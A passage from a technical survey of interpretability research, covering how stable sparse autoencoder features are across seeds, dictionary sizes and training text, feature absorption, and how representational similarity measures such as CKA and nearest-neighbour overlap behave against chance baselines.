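Longer SAE training makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs with different seeds on a middle layer of Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels, and compared them at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They counted a feature as stable only if it had a match in both other dictionaries. This is stricter than averaging over pairs, since a feature with an 80% chance of reappearing in each dictionary appears in both only 64% of the time. The results after 1 billion tokens were as follows.

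| Sparsity level k | Stable features | Units that never activate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3% | 69% |

For k = 64 and k = 128, the stable share rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. For k = 256 it stayed near zero. The many inactive units explain only part of this, because only about 16% of the active units were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the threshold of 0.7 with one adapted to each dictionary. This raised the share of matching features at k = 256 to at most 15%, compared with at least 66% at the other two values of k.

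They don't identify the cause, but k = 256 is a very weak restriction for this layer. Its activation vectors have 512 numbers, so the spark of any dictionary is at most 513. The classical guarantee requires a spark above 2k, so 256 is the largest k for which it could hold. With so many directions available for each vector, very different dictionaries can probably reconstruct it well. Gerasimov and colleagues found a milder version of the same trend in GPT-2, where raising k from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%.

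Training on more text doesn't seem to remove the instability completely. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell early and then stayed at about 8%, while the share of stable ones kept rising slowly. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima where training can end up. More text would not necessarily move an SAE out of one.

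Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training text instead of the seed. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5 million to 50 million tokens and matched their features to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit k on average over a batch of tokens, the share of matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For SAEs with a ReLU, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was close to the reference SAE's much earlier, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features have stopped changing.

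In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched units have the same number in both dictionaries (such as unit 2782 with unit 2782). This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so the SAEs probably shared a seed. If they did, the low agreement comes from the amount of text alone.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of text grows, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of it and one trained on all of it converge to the same features. The proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, so it doesn't settle whether real SAEs would converge.

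### Crowded directions and frequent features

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single dictionary which of its features would reappear. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable. Crowding alone scored 0.82, and six predictors combined scored 0.87.

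Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. An isolated direction should be easy to recover from every seed, while a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in placing the units. Features in crowded regions might match more often because they can be paired with a neighbour of their true counterpart, but the comparison of activations mentioned earlier is evidence against this. The median correlation between matched units was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. The correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, which indicates that crowded features were matched to their real counterparts. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain concepts that every run needs to represent, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

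This seems to conflict with the artificial example, where the features crowded into a plane were the unstable ones, but the plane is probably an extreme case. The unstable features in GPT-2 lie in a subspace with an effective dimension of about 460, and features can share a subspace of that size without being close to one another.

Lim and colleagues found that activation frequency, by contrast, was a weak predictor, with a score of 0.61. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had reported a strong relationship in *Position* for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. They matched the units of separately trained dictionaries one-to-one and grouped the pairs by how often they were active.

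| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The average cosine rises steadily across the frequency groups, but the lowest and highest groups together contain only 160 of more than 16,000 features. Within each of the three large groups, the cosines vary more than the averages differ between those groups. Calculated from the table, frequency group accounts for only about 6% of the total variance in cosine, so it predicts the cosines of individual features poorly despite the clear trend in the averages.

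The two studies also cover different features. Lim and colleagues excluded units with fewer than 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million. That cutoff would remove the two lowest groups in the table, where similarity changes most with frequency. Paulo and Belrose's results are consistent with both findings. The most frequently active units reappeared in all eight other dictionaries and the rarest in none, but many units without a match were more active than units that always had one.

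### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Average active units | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
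| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU version almost eliminates unstable features but reconstructs the vectors least accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each unit, loses much less accuracy.

Song and colleagues ranked the types differently, with TopK among the most consistent at an average cosine of about 0.80. Their average includes every unit, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active units that matched badly. They also chose the settings that made each type most consistent, whereas the table compares types at similar sparsity. These differences in measure and settings could explain the disagreement about TopK.

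*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* trains ordered dictionaries, in which the first few units, the first few dozen and so on must each reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can. Matching ignores the numbering of units, so any gain in agreement has to come from the extra restrictions on what the early units represent, not from the order itself. HierarchicalTopK uses a related idea, training one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once. In the table, its explained variance is 1.6 percentage points lower than TopK's.

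Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the directions themselves. They first group the activation vectors into 32,000 clusters and store the centre of each cluster as a row of a matrix C, which then stays fixed. The dictionary is

D = WC + Λ,

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. Each direction is thus a weighted average of cluster centres plus a limited adjustment, so it stays close to real activation vectors.

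On the image network DINOv2, the restriction raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. It also made the directions bunch together much more, so even unrelated directions would be more similar. Fel and colleagues tested only image networks. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

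Pooling combines features from several runs of an ordinary SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, dropped any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. They then trained the combined dictionary briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two standard interpretability tests and slightly worse on two that measure the effects of removing features.

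The main drawback is having to train several SAEs instead of one, although a modest number was enough. Pooling also discards features that appear in only a few runs, including any that are rare but meaningful. During the final training, some of the selected features moved to directions with lower reappearance rates. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can still help with reconstruction.

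### Agreement that comes from the method

Dictionaries could also agree because their training runs shared something besides the network. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, but they did not test a different order.

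Training SAEs from the same random seed can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. The shared seed may partly explain earlier evidence that features match from one layer to the next in those models.

The same concern applies to archetypal SAEs. In Fel and colleagues' published code outline, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the initial dictionary consists of the first cluster centres regardless of the seed. If their experiments used this starting point and the same centres in every run, some of the agreement existed before training. They have separate evidence that the method finds real structure. On artificial images that combined four known objects, individual units identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared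 with 80% to 83% for ordinary SAEs.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Most of the agreement between runs on the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on what the model has learned. The extracted features still aren't necessarily the variables the model uses.

For example, the blended tennis-and-England unit from earlier would reappear under every seed. Removing it would worsen the network's predictions, because it carries information about both topics. Pooling would also tend to keep it, since pooling selects features that recur across seeds.

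Disagreement between dictionaries is equally imperfect evidence that they have missed the true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 units. When features were matched one-to-one, the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their matches in a dictionary, but the features in two dictionaries had an average of only 0.77 with each other. Each SAE had found nearly all the true features, and its 80 extra units could differ from run to run.

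To expose the blended tennis unit, the analyst would have to change something that all the runs share, such as the texts or the size of the dictionary. Running more seeds wouldn't be enough.

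## How dictionary size and choice of text change the features

The number of units in a dictionary and the text it is trained on both affect which features it learns. Changing only the seed holds both constant. A larger dictionary may have several narrow units where a smaller one has a single broad unit, and a dictionary trained on web pages may lack a feature that matters in conversations with a chatbot. Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries keep dividing the same information in new ways or gradually approach one fixed set of features.

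### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has narrower units where a smaller one has a single broad unit. Leask and colleagues cite the example of base64, a way of writing data as text. A smaller dictionary had one unit for it, while a larger one had separate units for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letters of words, because the correct answer can be checked from the spelling. In one dictionary of about 16,000 units for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate units for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This kind of splitting does little harm because an analyst can easily recognise and combine the two units.

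Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary for the same model, unit 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines recall (the share of S-words that activate the unit) with precision (the share of the unit's activations that fall on S-words). But unit 6510 did not activate on the word "short". Unit 1085 activated on "short" and its variants, and its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S". That is about a fifth of unit 6510's cosine, but unit 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

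Chanin and colleagues then removed units one at a time while the model was naming the first letter of "short". Removing unit 1085, the "short" unit, had by far the largest effect on the answer. But removing it hardly changed the answer if they had already taken out the part of its direction that lay along the probe's direction. The unit had therefore absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

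This arrangement makes the SAE's activations sparser. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and h, each of length 1, and that the word "short" has the activation vector s + h. If the SAE had a separate unit for each direction, both would activate at strength 1. It can instead give the "short" unit the direction (s + h)/√2, activate it at strength √2, and leave the "starts with S" unit inactive for this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the number of active units falls from two to one and the total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41.

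Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, as in the calculation above.

To measure absorption in real models, they looked for words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main units. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other unit, partly aligned with the probe, affected the spelling much more than any other. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates absorption because it misses cases where several units share the absorbed feature or the main unit activates weakly. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same measure and their test for splitting, which checks whether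 adding a second unit raises F1 by more than 0.03.

### The case against canonical units

Splitting and absorption make it unclear whether any dictionary size is the right one. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken down further). They argue that SAEs don't find such a set.

Their evidence on completeness comes from SAE stitching, the procedure that produced the 0.7 threshold, which adds units from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. They applied it to GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units. One unit in the 1,536-unit dictionary represented the phrase "make sure", while the closest units in the 768-unit dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Where the "make sure" unit was active, the smaller dictionary's average squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

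Of the 1,536 units in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. Adding these units to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it lacked. Between dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of units had no close counterpart, so ordinary variation between runs explains little of the 43%.

Most of the remaining units in the larger dictionaries represented information that the smaller dictionary already captured, but more sparsely. Some were close to several units in the smaller dictionary, which suggests composition instead of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with three colours and three shapes. Six units, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time. If there are instead nine units, one for each combination such as "blue square", only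 one needs to be active. Composition can reduce the number of active units even if neither feature implies the other.

To test whether units are atomic, a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of 4 of its 2,304 meta-units. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The unit for rugby broke down into meta-units for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others.

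The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The shared components are unlikely to be a coincidence, because the formula for random directions given earlier implies that the best 4 of 2,304 random directions would account for at most about 8% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of the meta-units active for one unit and asked it to pick that unit's description out of five. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-units resembled the units of ordinary small dictionaries, and replacing their directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

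The unexplained 45%, however, could include components unique to individual units. Suppose the Einstein direction consists of a component unique to Einstein plus absorbed parts of "scientist" and "German". A meta-SAE with 2,304 units has no room for 49,152 unique components, so it would capture the shared parts and leave the rest unexplained. The results therefore show that the units are mixtures, but not that "Einstein" is only a combination of general concepts.

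Leask and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and did not test very large dictionaries.

### Features that recur at every size

According to the theory described earlier, growing dictionaries recover more and more of a fixed list of atoms. If so, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different texts should share features, and large enough dictionaries should recover both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues, who expected something different, tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. For each model, they trained nine dictionaries, ranging in size from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million texts, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries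 grew.

In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More frequent features were generally more likely to recur. Additional runs on Gemini were used to measure how much of the disagreement comes from dictionary size.

| Dictionary size and k | Matched under a new seed, same size | Matched in every larger dictionary | Matched in every larger dictionary if k = 128 |
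|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096, k = 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768, k = 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At size 32,768, changing only the seed leaves 45.5% of the directions unmatched, and requiring a match in both larger dictionaries raises this only to 51.5%. Size matters more for the smaller dictionaries. Raising the number of active units, k, from 32 to 128 at size 4,096 also left 28% of the Gemini directions without a match at the same size, about as many as had no match in all the larger dictionaries.

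These results are compatible with the stitching experiments because the two studies made different comparisons. Peng and colleagues asked how many of the small dictionary's features reappear in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how many of the large dictionary's features already exist in the smaller one. A larger dictionary can keep most of the old features and still consist mainly of new ones. For example, the 2,974 Gemini directions that recur from the dictionary of 4,096 correspond to about 2% of the units in the dictionary of 131,072.

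The conflict is over general features, which splitting should eliminate as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities by continent and country, and species by biological group. For each category, they chose the single unit and activation cutoff with the best F1 on one half of the data, then scored that pair on the other half. Average F1 was highest at a dictionary size of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of category, from the most general to the most specific.

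Some general features disappeared at middle dictionary sizes and then returned. The table shows the recall of the best Gemini unit for four groups of words beginning with "a".

| Dictionary size and k | "ah-" | "ab-" | "ap-" | "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048, k = 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072, k = 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of size 2,048, separate units for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had absorbed part of the "a" direction, and the "a" unit was usually inactive when one of them was active. In the largest dictionary, the "a" unit again responded to nearly all the words.

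### Why more active units bring general features back

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with units they call molecules, which blend several atoms. Suppose every text with the feature "cat" or "dog" also has the more general feature "pet". A dictionary with room for only one unit on this subject will blend all three features into a unit that responds to every pet. With room for two, it will have a "pet and cat" unit and a "pet and dog" unit, but no unit that responds to pets in general. With room for three, it can have a separate unit for each feature.

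A third unit is useful only if the SAE can activate two units for the same text. Suppose the directions for "pet" and "cat" are perpendicular and both features have strength 1 in a text. If only one unit can be active, a pure "pet" unit leaves a squared error of 1 and an equal blend of the two leaves none, so training favors the blend even in a very large dictionary. If two units can be active, separate "pet" and "cat" units also leave no error, and they do better than the blend when the proportions vary. With "pet" at 0.8 and "cat" at 0.3, the blend leaves a squared error of (0.8 − 0.3)²/2 = 0.125 and the separate units leave none.

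A real SAE has only k active units to represent everything in a text. When k is small, using one unit for "a" and another for "ab-" means leaving out some other property of the text. A larger k leaves room to represent both. When Peng and colleagues set k to 128 at the smaller sizes as well, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active units.

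The same experiment weakens the evidence that increasing dictionary size alone brings general features back. In the original series, k rose with size, so the higher k may have caused the recovery. A dictionary of 131,072 units with k = 32 would help separate the two explanations.

Setting k too high also causes SAEs to mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with an average of 11 active features per input. An SAE with the correct k recovered the features exactly. At k = 5, every unit mixed in parts of correlated features. At k = 18, many units were still correct, but others were mixtures. Lim and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-70M, which had almost no stable features at k = 256, may be an example of this problem in a real model.

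### What remains of the argument

The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied had between 35 and 44 active units on average, even though the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest. If that was too few active units, the meta-SAE's mixtures are the molecules that Peng and colleagues would predict, and they don't show that atomic units are impossible. The colours and shapes fit this reading. Units such as "blue square" help when the SAE must keep the number of active units low, but they can't reconstruct every input exactly if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently.

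The argument about completeness still stands, because small dictionaries lack information that larger ones contain, as the theory of atoms also implies. Peng and colleagues treat the units of their largest dictionary only as stand-ins for atoms, since they had no larger dictionary to compare it with. At size 32,768, fewer than half of the directions recurred in both larger dictionaries, so most of the rarer features have not yet been shown to be stable.

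It is also hard to tell which dictionary contains the basic units. Peng and colleagues took a unit from a dictionary of size 4,096 that responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. They approximated its direction with 17 directions from a dictionary of size 131,072, reaching a cosine of 0.975. Leask and colleagues instead broke down units of a large dictionary into the concepts of a small one. Each analysis treats one dictionary's units as basic and finds mixtures in the other, so breaking down a direction isn't enough to show which units are basic.

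A better test is whether the large dictionary's own directions still share components. Among the units for words starting with "a", the median cosine between directions was 0.144 at size 32,768 with k = 64, and 0.008 at size 131,072 with k = 128. This suggests the shared "a" component had largely disappeared. Training a meta-SAE on the whole larger dictionary would extend the test beyond this one family. If the dictionary's units are atoms, the meta-SAE should reconstruct their directions little better than it would unrelated ones.

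### The text used for extraction

A dictionary can also miss a feature because the feature is rare in its training text. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied this in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model that refuses some harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction by averaging the activation vectors at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. They then trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 units and 400 million training tokens. One used the Pile, a collection of largely web text, and the other used chatbot conversations.

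The two SAEs differed only moderately on general measures. The chat-text SAE explained 81% of the variance on conversations, compared with 75% for the web-text SAE, and the web-text SAE did better on web text. They differed much more in how well they captured the refusal direction. A single unit from the chat-text dictionary approximated this direction at least as well as 32 units from the web-text dictionary. The most relevant chat-text unit responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, while the closest web-text unit responded to words such as "bomb" and probably represented harm in general.

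Harmful instructions are much rarer in web text than other mentions of harm, so Kissane and colleagues suspect that the dictionary was too small to include a unit for them. They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so for this feature the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version. The study covered one small model and trained only one SAE for each combination of model version and text, so it can't show how much the results would vary between seeds.

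Training on very narrow text could cause a different problem. In a reply under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the writer guesses that an SAE trained only on refusals would have few concepts to learn and would use its spare units for niche combinations. If so, whether a dictionary is large depends on how varied the text is.

To test their second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of size 16,384 on five text collections, including one built from Wikipedia-based data sets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in the dictionary from another collection. For comparison, they also matched principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At most 15% of these matched, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections can't easily explain the agreement between SAEs. Features that were frequent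 in both collections matched most often, which fits the refusal example.

The overlap may be smaller for entirely separate texts, since only two of the ten pairs of collections had no data set in common. Different text doesn't explain all the mismatches, though. Changing only the seed left 13% of the Gemini directions unmatched at size 4,096 and 45.5% at size 32,768. Peng and colleagues don't report this same-text comparison at size 16,384, where it would show how much of the disagreement comes from the text.

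### From embeddings to the inner layers of chat models

Peng and colleagues used only embeddings of whole texts, and they suggest studying the inner layers of language models next. Those layers may behave differently because they produce a vector for every token and also have to carry variables for intermediate steps and for predicting the next word. Chanin and colleagues studied such layers and found more absorption in larger dictionaries. But they compared mainly two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 units, which may both be middle sizes for these layers.

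One could test this directly by training dictionaries of a few thousand to a million units on a middle layer of an open chat model, at several fixed values of k and with several seeds for each setting. If the theory of atoms holds in that layer, small dictionaries should share nearly as many features with every larger dictionary as with dictionaries of their own size trained with new seeds. Absorption of first letters should also eventually fall as the dictionaries grow, at a suitable k. If absorption instead rose with size at every k, that would support the view that larger dictionaries keep producing new mixtures.

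The analyst would also train dictionaries separately on web text, conversations and computer code, and look in each for a unit close to the refusal direction. The web-text dictionaries should contain one if they are large enough to include features as rare as harmful requests are in that text. If even the largest lacked this unit while a small dictionary trained on conversations had it, rarity alone would be a less convincing explanation for its absence.

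## Testing the similarity structure among inputs

Matching features one by one requires a rule for pairing them and, if the rule uses directions, a shared set of axes. Comparing relations among inputs requires neither. Suppose two networks process the same thousand headlines, each in its own activation space. An analyst can check whether headlines that lie close together in one space also lie close together in the other. If a headline about Wimbledon lies next to one about the French Open in both spaces, both networks represent the two as similar, even if they use different directions for tennis. A representation's similarity structure is the overall pattern of which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart.

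This comparison doesn't use a dictionary, so the instability of sparse autoencoders doesn't affect it. But the scores are easy to misread, because two unrelated networks can score 0.5 out of 1 on one popular measure. Much of the debate about whether large networks converge on one representation is about how to correct for this.

### Three measures of agreement

For n inputs, let xᵢ be the activation vector of input i in the first network and yᵢ its activation vector in the second. The two networks' vectors may have different dimensions, because none of the measures below compares an xᵢ directly with a yᵢ.

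Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. The usual version replaces each distance with its rank:

RSA = corr(rank ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, rank ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)

It is 1 if both networks order the pairs from nearest to farthest in the same way. Some studies replace the distance with another dissimilarity, such as one minus the correlation between the two vectors.

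Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The analyst subtracts each network's average vector, computes Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ for all i and j, and takes the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Linear CKA measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their representations. The RBF version replaces the inner product with exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), which is almost zero for distant pairs, so a small σ makes the score depend mainly on close pairs. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA can identify the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, where older measures failed.

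Mutual nearest neighbours compares only identities. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) the same for the second, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The measures ignore different changes to a representation. The table assumes that RSA uses ordinary distances and that CKA is linear.

| Change to one of the representations | RSA | CKA | mKNN |
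|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the space | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Scaling all distances by the same factor | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Changing distances but not their order | ignores | detects | ignores |
| Changing the order only among pairs that aren't neighbours | detects | detects | ignores |
| Stretching some directions more than others | usually detects | usually detects | detects if neighbours change |

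The theorem of Roeder and colleagues allows two models with identical predictions to differ by a stretch of this kind, so a CKA below 1 doesn't prove that they compute different things. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps would avoid this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure fails if the vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs. A linear map can then move the inputs anywhere, so the measure generally gives every representation the same score. They also argue that stretching matters in practice, because networks trained from different starts tend to share the directions along which their vectors vary most.

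### Two small examples

Suppose one representation places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 10, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 6. With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour overlap is 1, because in both representations the first two inputs are each other's nearest neighbour, the third is closest to the second, and the fourth is closest to the third.

The distances agree less well:

| Pair | First and second | First and third | First and fourth | Second and third | Second and fourth | Third and fourth |
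|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First representation | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Second representation | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.93. RSA, which uses ranks, gives 0.99 because the only difference in order is a tie in the second row. Linear CKA gives 0.96.

With only four inputs, chance could account for much of these high scores. Each input has only three possible neighbours, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. For points on a line, linear CKA also averages 1/3 if we pair the inputs of the two representations at random.

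The measures can disagree much more strongly, so a high global score doesn't guarantee any agreement about close neighbours. For example, one representation might place three texts on tennis at 0, 1 and 3 and three on algebraic geometry at 100, 101 and 103. A second representation swaps the last two texts within each group, putting the tennis texts at 0, 3 and 1 and the geometry texts at 100, 103 and 101. Every text now has a different nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 0, below the chance level of 1/5. Linear CKA is still 0.999, because the gap between the two subjects dominates the inner products.

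### How unrelated representations score

The null baseline is the expected score of unrelated representations, and it can be very high for uncorrected CKA. Suppose two networks each represent 1,001 inputs as vectors with 1,000 entries of pure noise, each with variance 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator of linear CKA can also be computed, up to a constant that cancels, by summing the squared covariances between every entry in the first network and every entry in the second.

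The true covariances are all zero. But an estimate from 1,001 inputs is never exactly zero, and its expected square is 1/1,000. There are a million pairs of entries, so the numerator is about 1,000. The denominator contains the same kind of sum for each network with itself. It has 1,000 variances with squares of about 1 and 999,000 covariances with expected squares of 1/1,000, so it comes to about 2,000. CKA multiplies the square roots of the two networks' sums, which again gives about 2,000, and the score is

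1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5.

For noise vectors with d entries, the same calculation gives approximately d/(n + d). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive the numerator in general form and confirm in simulations that the baseline rises with d/n.

Mutual nearest neighbours hardly has this problem. If two networks' representations of 1,001 inputs are unrelated, an input's 10 nearest neighbours in the second network are a random choice from the 1,000 other inputs. Each of its 10 nearest neighbours in the first network therefore has a 10/1,000 chance of being among them, regardless of width. In general, the baseline is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs.

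| Entries per vector, for 1,001 inputs | Linear CKA of pure noise | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The high CKA of wide noise reflects a real similarity, not simply an arithmetic error. In a very high-dimensional space, random points are all about equally far apart, so two clouds of such points have nearly the same geometry. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) treats this as the extreme case, in which an input resembles only itself. This match between the two clouds gives no information about which inputs belong together.

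Activation vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The similarity expected by chance depends on their effective dimension r, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal components divided by the sum of the squared variances. Averaging linear CKA over all possible pairings of the inputs gives a baseline of exactly √(r_X r_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.05 for two layers of effective dimension 50 and 0.39 for two of effective dimension 400. A larger network can therefore appear more similar to others just because its vectors spread over more directions.

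Longer vectors also inflate linear CKA when there is real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, linear CKA between two noisy versions of a shared signal approaches 1 as the vectors get longer, however weak the signal. With 1,001 inputs and vectors of 1,000 entries, for example, a true value of 0.25 gives an estimate of about 0.62.

Unbiased CKA removes most of this inflation by leaving out the terms that compare an input with itself. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that a bias remains in the denominator if the analyst records only a sample of each network's neurons. RSA doesn't need a correction for width, because a correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing the two lists, which keeps the baseline near zero.

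### The best of many layers

Analysts rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs and report the highest score. This tends to give deeper networks higher scores even if no layers are similar, because there are more pairs to compare. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed around the same average, the highest of 4 scores would be about 1 standard deviation above that average, and the highest of 768 would be about 3. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

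This advantage is small for nearest neighbours. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the standard deviation of the chance score is roughly 0.001, so taking the best of 768 scores raises the baseline only from 0.010 to about 0.013. The advantage can be much larger for CKA, because layers differ in effective dimension and the highest score tends to come from layers with the highest baselines.

### A permutation test

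Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a seven-step procedure that measures the chance level directly. Shuffling one network's inputs destroys any correspondence with the other network but leaves each network's geometry intact.

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and store the activation vectors of every layer.
2. Compute the chosen similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
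3. Shuffle the order of the inputs for the second network, using the same order for all its layers.
4. Compute the scores for all pairs of layers again and keep the highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random orders until there are K shuffled results. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
6. Sort the K shuffled results together with T, and take the value at position 0.95(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. For K = 200 this is the 191st of 201 values.
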